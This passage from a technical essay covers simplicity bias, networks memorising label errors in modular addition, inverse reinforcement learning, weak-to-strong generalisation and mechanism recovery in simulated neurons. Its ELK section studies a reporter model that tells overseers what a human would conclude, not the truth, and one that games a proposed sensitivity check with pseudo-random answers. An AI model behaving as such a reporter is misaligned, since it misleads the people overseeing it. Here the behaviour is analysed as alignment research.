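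Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer grids, and the relationship was almost a straight line over a large part of training, with an R² of 0.98. Both quantities rose during training, so these models became harder to compress as they learned. However, the fits leave out some checkpoints, and the estimates of λ depend on settings the researchers had to choose. Their informal derivation also predicts a straight line for the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but they report one for the number of levels itself. The two can look alike over a limited range. The experiments support λ as a measure of how much information is in the weights, but they didn't test whether a low λ makes a model's function closer to the truth.

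A low λ needn't mean a short program either. Suppose a computer misreads a certain symbol of a program with a small probability e each time it reads it. If one misreading spoils the output, the probability of a wrong output is proportional to e. A squared-error loss then grows as e², and the symbol contributes 1/2 to λ. If extra instructions make the computer read the symbol three times and go with the majority, it takes two misreadings to spoil the output. The error probability is then about 3e², the loss grows as e⁴, and the symbol's contribution falls to 1/4. Lengthening the program has therefore reduced this part of λ. The extra instructions contain symbols of their own, which may cancel this reduction, but the shorter program isn't guaranteed to have the lower λ. If networks favour a low λ, they may favour redundant computations that tolerate damage, even when the generating process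 has no such redundancy.

### Shortcuts and the amount of data

A simple function can also fit most of the data for the wrong reason. For example, a network might be trained to tell water birds from land birds on photographs in which water birds usually have water behind them. The background is easier to recognise than the bird and usually gives the right answer, but it gives the wrong one for a duck photographed on a lawn. Researchers call a feature like this a shortcut.

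Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat the choice between the background and the bird as a choice between two-part codes. Each candidate model has a fixed cost of L bits to state and a running cost of D bits per label, over and above what a code based on the true probabilities would need. The more complex model has the shorter total once the number of examples exceeds

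$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}$$

For example, if a rule that recognises the bird takes 2,000 more bits to state than one that recognises the background, and saves 0.05 bits per label, it gives a shorter total description only after 2,000 / 0.05 = 40,000 photographs. With 10,000 photographs, the background model's description is shorter by 1,500 bits. This is the same calculation used to find when the rule of addition was worth stating, except that here both candidates are rules.

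To test the account, Marty and colleagues made images of handwritten digits and trained small networks to say whether each digit was at least 5. In one experiment, they coloured the digits red or green so that the colour matched the label 75% of the time. Encoding a label then takes about 0.81 bits if only the colour is known, and none if the digit is known. The networks relied mainly on the colour when they had few examples and switched to the digit's shape when they had more.

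In the second experiment, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so even perfect digit recognition would give only 85% accuracy. Each image belonged to one of two environments in which the colours had opposite meanings, so colour alone was useless. But a column of pixels at the edge contained one of 100 patterns, 50 for each environment. A network that memorised all the patterns could identify the environment and therefore what the colour meant. The networks relied on the digit's shape when given a moderate number of examples, but switched to the patterns when given many more, which was a less welcome change than the one in the first experiment.

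The colour patterns followed the recorded labels, including the flipped ones, so a network that used them could predict both the errors and the correct labels. This brought it closer to predictive recovery but further from the error-free function, which depends only on the digit. The network would also fail in a new environment with unfamiliar patterns. More data made the networks more accurate on records like those they had seen but less reliable on all others, so in this case a smaller dataset would have kept them closer to the correct rule.

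The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across many versions of the task. Making the colour less reliable made the networks switch to digits earlier, and adding more edge patterns made them switch to those patterns later. The calculation predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually, presumably because a network can use two features at once.

The high correlation is somewhat less surprising given how Marty and colleagues measured the cost of stating a model. They trained networks of the same kind on data where only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss before each network had learned it:

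$$L \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{p_N(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_i(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

Here pᵢ is the network after training on the examples before the i-th, and p_N is the final one. A feature counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples. The experiment therefore shows that one can tell in advance which feature a network will use from how quickly it learns each one separately and how well each one predicts. It doesn't independently show that the chosen features have short programs. The networks were also small, and the candidate models never combined features.

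### From "simple" to "true"

For a network's simplicity bias to lead to the generating process's error-free function, four claims have to hold:

- Training finds functions roughly in proportion to the share of weight settings that compute them.
- The functions with a large share have short descriptions.
- The error-free function has a short description in the same language.
- No other function that fits the record is simpler, or costs so little extra that its better fit makes up for it.

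The 2020 experiments support the first claim fairly well, at least for small tasks and networks whose training is stopped early. The second claim has good support for functions of seven binary inputs. The evidence for larger networks is less direct, and a solution can be simple by one measure but not by another. For example, a short program may need a large circuit, and a solution with a low λ may be redundant.

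The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. Sterkenburg points out in his work on Solomonoff induction that every computable predictor is simple under some description, and the invariance theorem is little help when the descriptions are short. The single unit from earlier has this problem on a small scale. It computes "x₁ or x₂" twice as often as "x₁ and x₂", although the two functions differ only in which value is called 0 and which is called 1. If the inputs were −1 and 1 instead, the two functions would be equally likely.

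A network's architecture and the coding of its inputs fix the language used to measure simplicity, so nobody can choose a convenient one afterwards. But this reduces "simple" to "common among networks of this kind". Whether such functions are also common among real processes is an empirical question, and calling them simple doesn't help to answer it.

The main objection in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) is to this step. Classical learning theory has theorems that connect simplicity to accuracy on new data, but they concern the simplicity of a whole class of models. If a class is too inflexible to fit arbitrary labels, then with enough data, every model in it will probably have about the same error on new cases as on the training data. The individual models can be arbitrarily complicated, and the theorems don't assume that simple models are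 more likely to be true. A simple class may contain only bad models, in which case their training error will be high.

These theorems can't explain networks that fit noisy labels exactly. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a network with no training errors will still disagree with at least 10% of new noisy labels, however much data it was trained on. Such networks can still predict well, and the usual explanation is that training selects a simple model from among those that fit perfectly. This explanation relies on the simplicity of an individual model, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects that kind of simplicity to accuracy on new data. They think the name "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar rule of method.

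There are results that appear to contradict them. Choose any code for functions before seeing the data, and let L be the number of bits it assigns to a function. With probability at least 1 − δ (where δ is now a small chance of failure), every function that matches all n randomly drawn training labels has an error rate on new cases below

$$\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

With 3,830 clean entries and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 3.7% for the 200-bit rule of addition. It rises to 83% for a function that takes 4,600 bits, which guarantees very little. Musat derives a bound of this kind from the weight norm of a looped network.

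But the bound holds for any code. One could give a two-bit codeword to the function that answers 7 to every sum, and the bound would still be valid, but it would be useless because that function doesn't match the data. The guarantee is strong only when a function with a short codeword fits the data, and whether one does depends on the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues make much the same objection to existing bounds of this type. Their objection therefore seems right, within limits. No theorem guarantees that some network with a short description will fit a large amount of data, but if one does, that is good evidence that it will predict well on similar data.

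### Are real data simple in the right way?

The best reply is that real data have structure that matches the bias. Earlier work, described in the introduction, found that real datasets compress far better than random ones. In the Boolean experiments, a strong bias helped on simple targets but not on complex ones. Since networks generalise well on photographs and text, the functions behind these tasks are presumably simple in the way the bias favours.

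Networks' success is reasonable evidence that their simplicity bias suits these tasks, but explaining that success by the simplicity of the world can easily become circular. If the only reason to believe the world is simple is that networks succeed, its simplicity can't also explain why they succeed. The compression results partly avoid this problem because one can compress a dataset without training the network in question. However, a general-purpose file compressor and an image network may exploit different patterns, so success with one doesn't guarantee success with the other.

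Sterkenburg and colleagues also discuss the possibility that the simplicity comes from the way people prepare data. People choose what to photograph, crop the pictures, and sort them into ten distinct categories, and these decisions may partly create the patterns that a network finds easily. This would help to explain why networks predict accurately, but it would weaken the case that they recover the generating process, because some of the simplicity would come from the preparation.

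The fourth claim can fail even if the error-free function is simple. A shortcut can be simpler than the correct rule, and an environment-specific cue can be more complex but fit the record better. The copyist's habit at multiples of ten is an example of the second case. Addition with a clause for the habit is more complex than addition alone, but it is still simple by any reasonable measure and soon gives the shorter total description. A network that behaves like the digit classifiers should therefore learn the habit as well as addition.

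## What networks learn from wrong labels

A network that reproduces every entry in the copyist's table, including the random slips, can't be computing addition alone. It may have stored all the entries separately, or it may add and then override the sum wherever the copyist slipped. Both networks give the same answers on the training data, but only the second gives the right answers for cells left out of training. Modular addition is a convenient test case because researchers know what the weights look like when a network adds.

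### Adding with cosine waves

Doshi and colleagues mainly studied networks with one hidden layer of 500 units, on sums modulo 97 instead of 113. Each unit k stores a number U for every possible first term m and a number V for every possible second term n. It adds the two numbers, squares the result and passes it to each possible answer q with a weight W. The score of answer q is therefore

$$f_q(m,n) = \sum_k W_{qk}\,(U_{km} + V_{kn})^2$$

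and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. In the solution that works on unseen sums, the stored numbers follow cosine waves. With p as the modulus, and leaving out a common scale factor, they are

$$U_{km} = \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{p}\sigma_k m + \phi_k\right),\quad V_{kn} = \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{p}\sigma_k n + \chi_k\right),\quad W_{qk} = \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{p}\sigma_k q + \phi_k + \chi_k\right)$$

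The frequency σₖ is the number of complete waves between 0 and p, and the offsets φₖ and χₖ are random. Squaring U + V produces the product 2UV. The product of two cosines splits into one cosine of the sum of their angles and one of the difference, so the unit now contains a wave that depends on m + n. Multiplying by W splits this wave again, and in one of the resulting terms the offsets cancel:

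$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{p}\sigma_k (m+n-q)\right)$$

The other terms still contain random offsets, so they average out over many units. The remaining score is an average of cosines, one for each frequency.

The right answer to 100 + 50 modulo 113 is 37. This makes m + n − q equal to 113, which is a whole number of waves at every frequency, so every cosine equals 1. For the wrong answer 38, m + n − q is 112. The cosine at frequency 1 is 0.998, which barely separates the two answers, but at frequency 56 it is −0.9996. Averaged over all 56 frequencies, every wrong answer scores about −0.01.

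### The rule and its exceptions in one network

In their main experiment, Doshi and colleagues trained a network on half the table and replaced 35% of the training labels (about 1,650 of 4,700) with random ones. Without weight decay or any similar measure, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the training labels, including the corrupted ones, and the unseen sums, which shows that a function can fit wrong labels and still contain the rule.

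To find out which units did what, the researchers measured how closely each unit's weights resemble a single wave. They used the inverse participation ratio (IPR). If ũᵣ is the strength of frequency r in a list of weights u, then

$$\text{IPR}(u) = \frac{\sum_r |\tilde u_r|^4}{\left(\sum_r |\tilde u_r|^2\right)^2}$$

This measure is 1/p when the strength is spread evenly over all frequencies, and it rises as the strength concentrates in a few. The units in the trained network fell into two groups, one with high values and one with low.

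Doshi and colleagues then removed units one at a time. When they started with the lowest IPR, accuracy on the corrupted labels fell steadily, while accuracy on clean labels and unseen sums stayed high. When they started with the highest, the network could no longer add but still reproduced the corrupted labels. These removals are better evidence than the existence of two groups alone, because they show that the network needed the units with low IPR to reproduce the corrupted labels and the periodic units, which have high IPR, to add.

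Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting every detail of its training data, changed what the network learned. With moderate weight decay, it memorised only some of the corrupted labels. With stronger weight decay, it memorised none, and its training accuracy levelled off near 65%, the share of uncorrupted labels. It gave the true sums for the corrupted entries, despite being trained on wrong ones. With even stronger weight decay, it learned the rule and then lost it as the weights shrank towards zero.

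Dropout and batch normalisation also reduced memorisation in these small networks. Dropout switches off units at random during training, and batch normalisation rescales each unit's output.

| Method | Effect on the memorising units | Effect in small transformers and three-layer networks |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Almost all become periodic | Needed for the network to ignore every wrong label |
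| Dropout | Almost all become periodic | Mostly prevents the network from learning either the rule or all the errors |
| Batch normalisation | They remain, but the network gives them less weight | The network learns both the rule and the errors |

Dropout favours the rule over memorised exceptions because only the rule's units are redundant. Sums modulo 97 need at most 49 frequencies, so a network with 500 units can have about ten units for each frequency, and losing one makes little difference. Batch normalisation seems to work more like pruning, since the memorising units remain but contribute less to the output.

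Doshi and colleagues tested corruption rates from 0 to 90%, a range that includes the copyist's 10% error rate. However, in their maps of these outcomes, the rule and the errors "coexist" whenever accuracy on both training labels and unseen sums is at least 90%. At corruption rates below 10%, a network that ignores every error also meets this condition, so the maps can't distinguish the two outcomes there.

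Memorising the errors does limited harm in a table like this. If a network trains on half of the copyist's table and memorises the copyist's errors, its match with a fresh copy drops from 90% to 81% on that half but stays at 90% on the other, so it matches 85.5% of the cells overall.

### When most of the labels are wrong

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, corrupted up to 80% of the training labels. They trained on half of the table modulo 113, so at 80% corruption a network saw about 1,280 correct entries and 5,100 wrong ones. By the code lengths used earlier, the rule still saves about 0.65 bits per entry, or 4,200 bits in total, so the shortest description of the training data includes the rule. Their networks had up to 4,097 ReLU units.

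At this level of noise, the networks had learned addition even though they answered unseen sums poorly. Liu and Lu found the strongest frequency in each unit's output weights, kept only that frequency in all of the unit's weights, and deleted the rest. The filtered network was almost perfect on unseen sums. When they ran the deleted part as its own network, it mostly reproduced the wrong labels.

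The filter imposes a single wave on each unit, but addition also requires that the offsets of the two input waves add up to the offset of the output wave. Liu and Lu found this relation, which the filter doesn't impose, in networks trained at 30% noise. When they replaced the ReLU function with squaring after training, accuracy on unseen sums stayed the same or improved, while the fit to the wrong labels got worse. Together, these results make a good case that training, rather than the filter, had produced the rule and that the memorised errors were masking it in the output.

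So separate units don't always do the adding and the memorising. When Liu and Lu selected whole units by their IPR, accuracy improved somewhat at light noise, but much less than with the filter. Applying the filter to the units they kept didn't recover the full benefit either, so the discarded units must have held part of the rule. The clean separation that Doshi and colleagues found may depend on their squaring units and lower noise. Finding the rule in the noisier networks required knowing beforehand that it would consist of waves.

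Liu and Lu found that their networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones at the very start of training, and they saw the same order on images of handwritten digits. This was surprising because a common recommendation for noisy data is to stop training early, on the theory that networks fit typical examples before they memorise errors. In both experiments the network processed the whole training set at every step, so the result may not apply to training in small batches.

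In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose that the loss falls faster on some randomly labelled examples because they share both a first term and a label, so one change to the weights for that first term helps with all of them. Clean examples with the same first term never share an answer, because each second term gives a different correct sum.

Their analysis also explains where the waves come from. If û, v̂ and ŵ are the strengths of one frequency in a unit's three lists of weights, then early in training

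$$\frac{d\hat u}{dt} \approx C\,\hat w\,\overline{\hat v} - \lambda \hat u$$

where λ is the weight decay, C is a constant and the bar marks a complex conjugate, which keeps track of the offsets. Similar equations hold for v̂ and ŵ. Each list grows in proportion to the product of the other two, so growth accelerates, and the frequency that happens to start with the best combination soon dominates the unit. Weight decay eliminates units in which no frequency starts strongly enough.

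Random errors barely disturb this process. If a fraction α of the labels is random, the average push towards each wave is multiplied by 1 − α but keeps its direction. With 80% of labels random, for example, the push is a fifth as strong. Sampling also adds random variation that averages zero.

Weight decay mattered more in Wang and colleagues' experiments than in the earlier ones. They trained a network on 80% of the table, with 10% of the labels corrupted. Doshi and colleagues' network had learned the rule without weight decay, but without it this network memorised all its training data and got none of the unseen sums right. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it learned both the rule and the errors. At 0.0005 it learned only the rule, and at 0.001 it failed to converge. Small differences in set-up can therefore determine whether a network that fits wrong labels also learns the rule.

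### When fitting the noise does little harm

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts well. Theorists have worked out the conditions for it most fully in linear regression. Suppose a few features determine the true output and many weak random features are unrelated to it. Among the models that fit the noisy examples exactly, the one with the smallest weights stores most of the noise in the weak features. A new example has a different combination of weak features, so the stored errors mostly cancel in the model's prediction.

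This adds roughly n/(D − n) times the noise variance to the variance of a new prediction. For 1,000 examples and 100,000 weak features, the added error has a standard deviation about a tenth of the noise's. With 1,100 weak features, it is about three times the noise's, because the model can only just fit the data and needs large weights to do so. The weak features must also be weak enough, or the model will store part of the rule in them too.

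Liu and Lu observed a similar pattern. As they added units to their networks, errors on unseen sums rose until the networks were just large enough to fit every label, then fell again in larger networks.

Overfitting stops being benign when new cases closely resemble the old ones. If an example recurs exactly, the model repeats its stored error, which is why the network in the last calculation for the copyist's table matched only 81% of the cells it had trained on. The argument also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the inputs. Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel, because a new example that fits the pattern will have the same error.

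### An error that costs the network nothing

If the copyist makes no random slips but habitually writes answers one too high at multiples of ten, 10.6% of the table is wrong. The simplest model of this table includes the habit as a short clause in the rule.

This error adds even less complexity to a network of cosine waves. Each unit stores a separate number for every first term. If every unit stores the number for 11 in place of the number for 10, the network outputs 18 for 10 + 7 and makes the same mistake with any other second term. Making this change for all 12 multiples of ten reproduces the error in full, requires no extra units, and hardly changes the total size of the weights.

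None of the experiments above tested this kind of error, but the calculation suggests their remedies would fail. Weight decay removes random exceptions because storing them takes extra weight, whereas storing this error takes almost none. Pruning can't remove it either, because the units that produce it also do the addition. In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, random labels leave the average direction of training unchanged, but here every affected example pushes the stored number for 10 towards the one for 11.

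Liu and Lu's frequency filter would probably remove the copyist's errors, because it keeps only an exact wave in each unit, and an exact wave cannot contain jumps at multiples of ten. But it would also remove the jumps from a table whose maker had intended them. The filter corrects the copyist's errors only because the analyst has assumed that the true answers follow a regular wave.

Weaker assumptions achieve less. An analyst who knows that order doesn't matter in addition will notice that the entries 10 + 7 = 18 and 7 + 10 = 17 conflict. Using the same stored numbers for both terms builds this symmetry into a network. Liu and Lu mention that such a network can't memorise errors that differ between the two orders. It therefore couldn't fit both entries, but the symmetry alone doesn't determine which one is correct.

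### Splitting behaviour into goals and biases

When we decide that the copyist meant to write 17, we are judging what the copyist was trying to do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether behaviour alone can support such judgements. The question comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer people's goals from their actions so that a machine can pursue the same goals. Many of these methods assume that people act optimally apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes.

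In their set-up, a policy π gives the action that a person takes in each situation. A reward function R gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1, which represents what the person wants. A planner p turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely, so further observation of the person can't help. For the copyist, a situation is a pair of terms and an action is the answer written down. At least five pairs are compatible with the same table:

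| Reward function | Planner | What it implies about the copyist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the true sum, 0 otherwise | Picks the best answer, but goes one higher at multiples of ten | Wants true sums and has a bad habit |
| 0 for everything | Writes these entries whatever the reward | Wants nothing |
| 1 for the entry actually written, 0 otherwise | Picks the answer with the highest reward | Wants exactly these entries and never errs |
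| −1 for the entry actually written, 0 otherwise | Picks the answer with the lowest reward | Wants anything but these entries and always fails |
| −1 for the true sum, 0 otherwise | Reverses the sign of the reward, then acts like the first planner | Wants wrong sums and is very bad at getting them |

The three middle rows are the degenerate pairs. They exist for any behaviour, and so does a version of the last row. For any planner p, define its negative by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged.

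A preference for short descriptions might be expected to rule out such contrived pairs, but it doesn't. Any compatible pair contains enough information to produce the policy, since one only has to apply the planner to the reward. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself:

$$K(p, R) \ge K(\pi) - c$$

Each degenerate pair, in turn, takes only a few instructions to build from the policy. For the third row, the instructions are "give 1 to whatever π does" and "pick the highest", so

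$$K(p_{\text{degenerate}}, R_{\text{degenerate}}) \le K(\pi) + c'$$

If c and c′ are small, the degenerate pairs are about as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Reversing the signs of a pair also takes only a few instructions, so a person's true goals and their opposites are about equally simple. A machine that took the last row to be the copyist's goal would fill new tables with wrong answers.

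Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that for real people, the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person may judge differently when the questions come in another order. A specific division into goals and biases therefore contains information that isn't in the behaviour. They present the claim about greater complexity as a conjecture, and their arguments for it are mostly qualitative. It seems false in the copyist's case, since the first row takes about as many bits as the others, but simplicity still doesn't select that row.

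Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the result depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could give the sensible pair the shortest description. They therefore restrict the claim to languages in which the operations above, such as picking a maximum or reversing a sign, are short, as they are in most ordinary languages. A language that favoured the sensible pair would need a built-in account of human goals.

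Another reply is that people constantly infer each other's goals and often agree. The researchers think people can do this because they share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. If so, the theorem is less discouraging than it sounds. In the copyist's case, assuming that people who write out sums usually try to get them right would exclude the last four rows. This assumption is short, but it can't be learned from the tables, however many there are.

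An observer might also study how the person's brain produces an action, instead of only the behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover this evidence, because it treats a planner as a function from rewards to policies. If the copyist first works out 17 and then writes 18, that favours the first row. The observer would still have to assume that the number worked out first is the intended one.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the answer

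The same problem arises for a machine that learns from people's answers. Christiano and colleagues set the camera example from the introduction in a vault containing a diamond. They attach a reporter to the predictive model, an extra part that reads the model's internal variables and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People watch the footage and supply the training answers.

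"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares two reporters. The direct translator finds the model's own variables for the diamond and converts them into an answer. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and leaves no visible trace, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

Any predictable mistake in the training answers favours the simulator, which reproduces it. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and people get 1% of them wrong in predictable ways. A code based on the translator needs about 0.08 bits per answer to record these errors. If the simulator takes 40,000 more bits to state than the translator, it gives the shorter total description once there are more than about 500,000 answers. The same trade-off determines when a network should switch from one feature to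 another.

Christiano and colleagues consider such mistakes the more manageable part of the problem. One could penalise an answer only if people are confident that an alternative is better, which would remove many arbitrary differences between people's answers and the truth. People could also use another model to find possible errors in their judgements, and leave doubtful cases unlabelled. A reporter that learns from fewer examples would also tolerate a higher error rate.

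Both reporters give the same answers in situations that people understand, so even perfect training answers from those situations don't determine which reporter is learned. That depends on the learner's inductive bias. If the bias is towards simplicity, the translator may be simpler when the model's concepts are close to ours, because it only has to locate a few of them, while the simulator needs a whole account of human reasoning. But the translation gets longer as the model's concepts become less like ours, and the account of human reasoning stays the same length. If the model represents the vault as a vast number of particles, a rule that picks out "the diamond" may be longer than a description of how a person interprets a video.

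In the copyist example, reporting the true sum can be simpler or more complex than reporting the copyist's entry. If the training rows contain no multiples of ten, "report the true sum" and "report what the copyist would write" both match all the answers, and the first is simpler because it has no extra clause. But suppose the reporter reads from a model that already predicts the copyist's tables. That model has to compute the copyist's entry to output it, and may never compute the true sum separately, as in the network that stores the number for 11 under 10. Reporting the copyist's entry is then simpler.

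Penalising computing time instead of length helps somewhat, because the translator can reuse what the model has already computed, while the simulator has to infer from the footage what a human would conclude. Christiano and colleagues found this more promising than penalising length, but it works only if the training questions are hard enough that this inference takes a lot of computation. They also considered penalising reporters that rely on the predicted footage, which the model computes last, but this too fails in some cases. For example, a thief may disable the camera before deciding whether to steal anything, and a reporter can already predict at that point that people will believe the diamond is safe.

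The Alignment Research Center, where this work began, later discussed other people's proposals in *ELK prize results*. One was to reward reporters whose answers respond to changes in the model's internal state, since the simulator looks only at the footage. A bad reporter could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary without being any more accurate.

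The simulator is only one example of a bad reporter. *clarifying what elk is trying to achieve* notes that a reporter could match every training answer by doing its own reasoning from the inputs, without imitating a person, so ruling out human imitation would not guarantee a truthful reporter. These arguments describe possibilities and don't show how often ordinary training produces each kind of reporter.

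### Students that outperform their teachers

Some evidence comes from experiments that train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. Burns and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises their main result. They trained a GPT-4-level model only on the answers of a GPT-2-level model. The stronger model made up a substantial part of the performance gap between the two, although its training rewarded it for matching the weaker model's answers, including the wrong ones. The question of when a strong model copies a weaker one's errors is still open.

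Later theory relates the student's gain to how much it disagrees with the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the basic inequality as

$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{Misfit} - \epsilon)$$

The misfit is how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder that depends on the set-up. If the teacher's error is 0.10, the misfit 0.06 and ε 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.05. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has no misfit, so the inequality does not guarantee any improvement.

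Disagreement helps only if ε is small. The same paper identifies an ideal case in which ε vanishes because the student's predictions match the average of the teachers that could have gone with that student. Averaging removes mistakes that vary from one possible teacher to another, much as independent errors cancel across many copies of the table, but it can't remove mistakes that all the possible teachers share.

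Researchers have proposed several reasons why a student model might not copy its teacher's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier theory in which the student improves because it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists other reasons, including stronger regularisation and stopping training before the student has learned the errors. It also analyses a linear student that can represent the same functions as its teacher and is trained until it converges. There, the number of examples the teacher labels matters, and once the student has more features than the teacher, the student's width also matters.

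Apart from width, most of these reasons limit how closely the student fits its labels. They should protect against errors that are hard to fit, such as random slips, but the copyist's habit is easy to fit. A very capable student may also be better at predicting its teacher's mistakes, so the improvement seen with one pair of models may not continue as the gap in capability between student and teacher widens.

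A different explanation is that the student already represents the right answer from its earlier training, and the weak labels only indicate which task to perform. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes this as the usual assumption and stresses the need to check whether the student does represent the answer. It also describes a method from the 2023 work that adds a loss term to strengthen the student's confidence in its own predictions, which makes it less likely to adopt the teacher's label when the two disagree.

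*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies patterned errors in cases where the teacher's labels and the data share a systematic bias, such as when a certain kind of object usually appears against the same background. It proposes training the student on the teacher's labels, selecting the examples on which the student is confident, and training it again on those examples with a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

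Both methods rely on the student's confidence, which is useful only if it comes from a source without the same bias as the labels. A student that had learned ordinary arithmetic before it saw the copyist's table would be confident that 10 + 7 is 17, and could reject the entry that reads 18. If it had instead trained on the same copyist's tables, it would be just as confident in 18.

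## Tests on systems whose mechanism is known

The copyist's habit is hard to detect because the learner has only the copyist's tables. In a simulation, experimenters can withhold the equations and hidden states while a model trains, then use them to check what the model recovered. Zang and colleagues did this with the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron. As the introduction described, their model encoded a hidden state well but implied the wrong rates of change.

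### Three gates and four tests

In the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the voltage V across a nerve cell's membrane depends on sodium and potassium currents. Three gates, each with a value between 0 (closed) and 1 (open), control these currents. The sodium current is proportional to m³h and the potassium current to n⁴. Each gate x moves towards a level that depends on the voltage:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{x_\infty(V) - x}{\tau_x(V)}$$

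Here $x_\infty(V)$ is the level at which the gate would settle if the voltage stayed constant, and $\tau_x(V)$ is the time constant, which sets how quickly it gets there. The m gate is the fastest, with a time constant of about half a millisecond or less in the test data.

Zang and colleagues simulated 2,600 trajectories under eight kinds of stimulation. Three were current clamp, in which the experimenter injects a chosen current and records the voltage, and five were voltage clamp, in which the experimenter imposes a voltage and records the current. The model received 15 milliseconds of the current and voltage and had to predict the response over the next 20 milliseconds.

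The researchers built some physics into the model. Each of its K internal variables moves towards a voltage-dependent level, as the gates do, and the model's current is a sum of terms that resemble channel currents. The model had to learn everything else, including the powers in m³h and n⁴ and how the levels and time constants depend on voltage.

The trained models had to pass four tests. First, the researchers measured prediction error. Second, they fitted a map from each model's internal variables and the voltage to the true gates, and checked it on held-out trajectories from the same kinds of stimulation. Third, they applied this kind of map to four new kinds of stimulation without refitting it. Fourth, they used a map to convert the model's rates of change into rates for the gates, and compared these with the true equation.

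Prediction error, as a fraction of the response's standard deviation, fell from 0.63 with one internal variable to 0.455 with three. The error's standard deviation across training runs fell from 0.039 with two variables to 0.0004 with three. Someone with only the recordings might reasonably conclude, correctly, that the neuron has three hidden variables besides the voltage.

These three-variable models encoded the gates almost perfectly under familiar stimulation, with an average R² of 0.995, but the R² was only 0.378 under new kinds of stimulation. Six-variable models reached 0.841 under the new kinds, even though nearly all the larger models still varied mostly along three directions. So the smallest model that predicted reliably was not the best at recovering the hidden states.

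### Accurate states, wrong rates

The fourth test produced the mismatch mentioned in the introduction. Under voltage clamp, the decoded m gate was accurate, but the R² for its rate of change was only 0.271 with three variables and 0.109 with six.

To see where this error comes from, let $\hat x$ be the decoded value of a gate, F the rate of change that the model implies, and f the true equation above. Adding and subtracting the true rate at the decoded value gives

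$$F - f(x,V) = \big[F - f(\hat x,V)\big] - \frac{\hat x - x}{\tau_x(V)}$$

The bracket measures the error in the rate at the value the model has reached. The last term comes from the error in that value. If the decoded gate is off by 0.01, this term is 0.002 per millisecond when the time constant is 5 milliseconds, and 0.2 per millisecond when it is 0.05 milliseconds. The two terms can also cancel or reinforce each other, so models with almost the same accuracy on the gates can have very different errors in their rates.

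In one analysis of the three-variable models, the error in the gate's value contributed about three times as much as the bracket, but it doesn't explain everything. Zang and colleagues also started the true equation from the model's decoded value, which removes the last term, and compared its changes with the model's over the next 0.1 milliseconds. For m, the R² was only 0.14, compared with 0.34 for S4D, a general-purpose sequence model that predicted better.

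To check whether the test was too strict, the researchers replaced the model's variables with the true gates, mixed together by a known reversible formula. The same procedure recovered the rates of m with an R² of 0.995 for one formula and 0.970 for another, so a model that had learned the right dynamics could have passed.

The main dataset contained no observation noise, so noise can't explain the failure. Adding noise did fairly little harm. With 40% noise and only one reading in fifty from the recent history, the prediction error of the three-variable models rose from 0.443 to 0.524. In a related set of models, the R² for the gates under new stimulation fell by only 0.03 to 0.04. A noise-free record wasn't enough to recover the mechanism, whereas the optimistic argument is mainly about keeping noise out of the model.

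### What a wiring diagram adds

The neuron models had to infer hidden variables from two recorded quantities. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, made the problem easier by recording everything. They used a simulated zebrafish larva that turns to follow moving stripes. The modelled part of its brain has 36 units. Early units receive motion signals from the eyes, late units combine them, and command units control swimming.

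The researchers recorded the activity of all 36 units, the signals from the eyes, and whether the fish was swimming. Together, these exactly determine each unit's next activity. They then had a language model write and revise programs that predict the activity, and scored each program on data it had not been trained on. The best program's error was almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting methods on familiar patterns of moving stripes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on a new pattern.

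Lueckmann and colleagues compared mechanisms by calculating how much a small change in each unit's activity would affect every other unit at the next step. The late units in the true circuit respond to the early units and not to each other, but in the best program they depended mainly on the late units' past activity.

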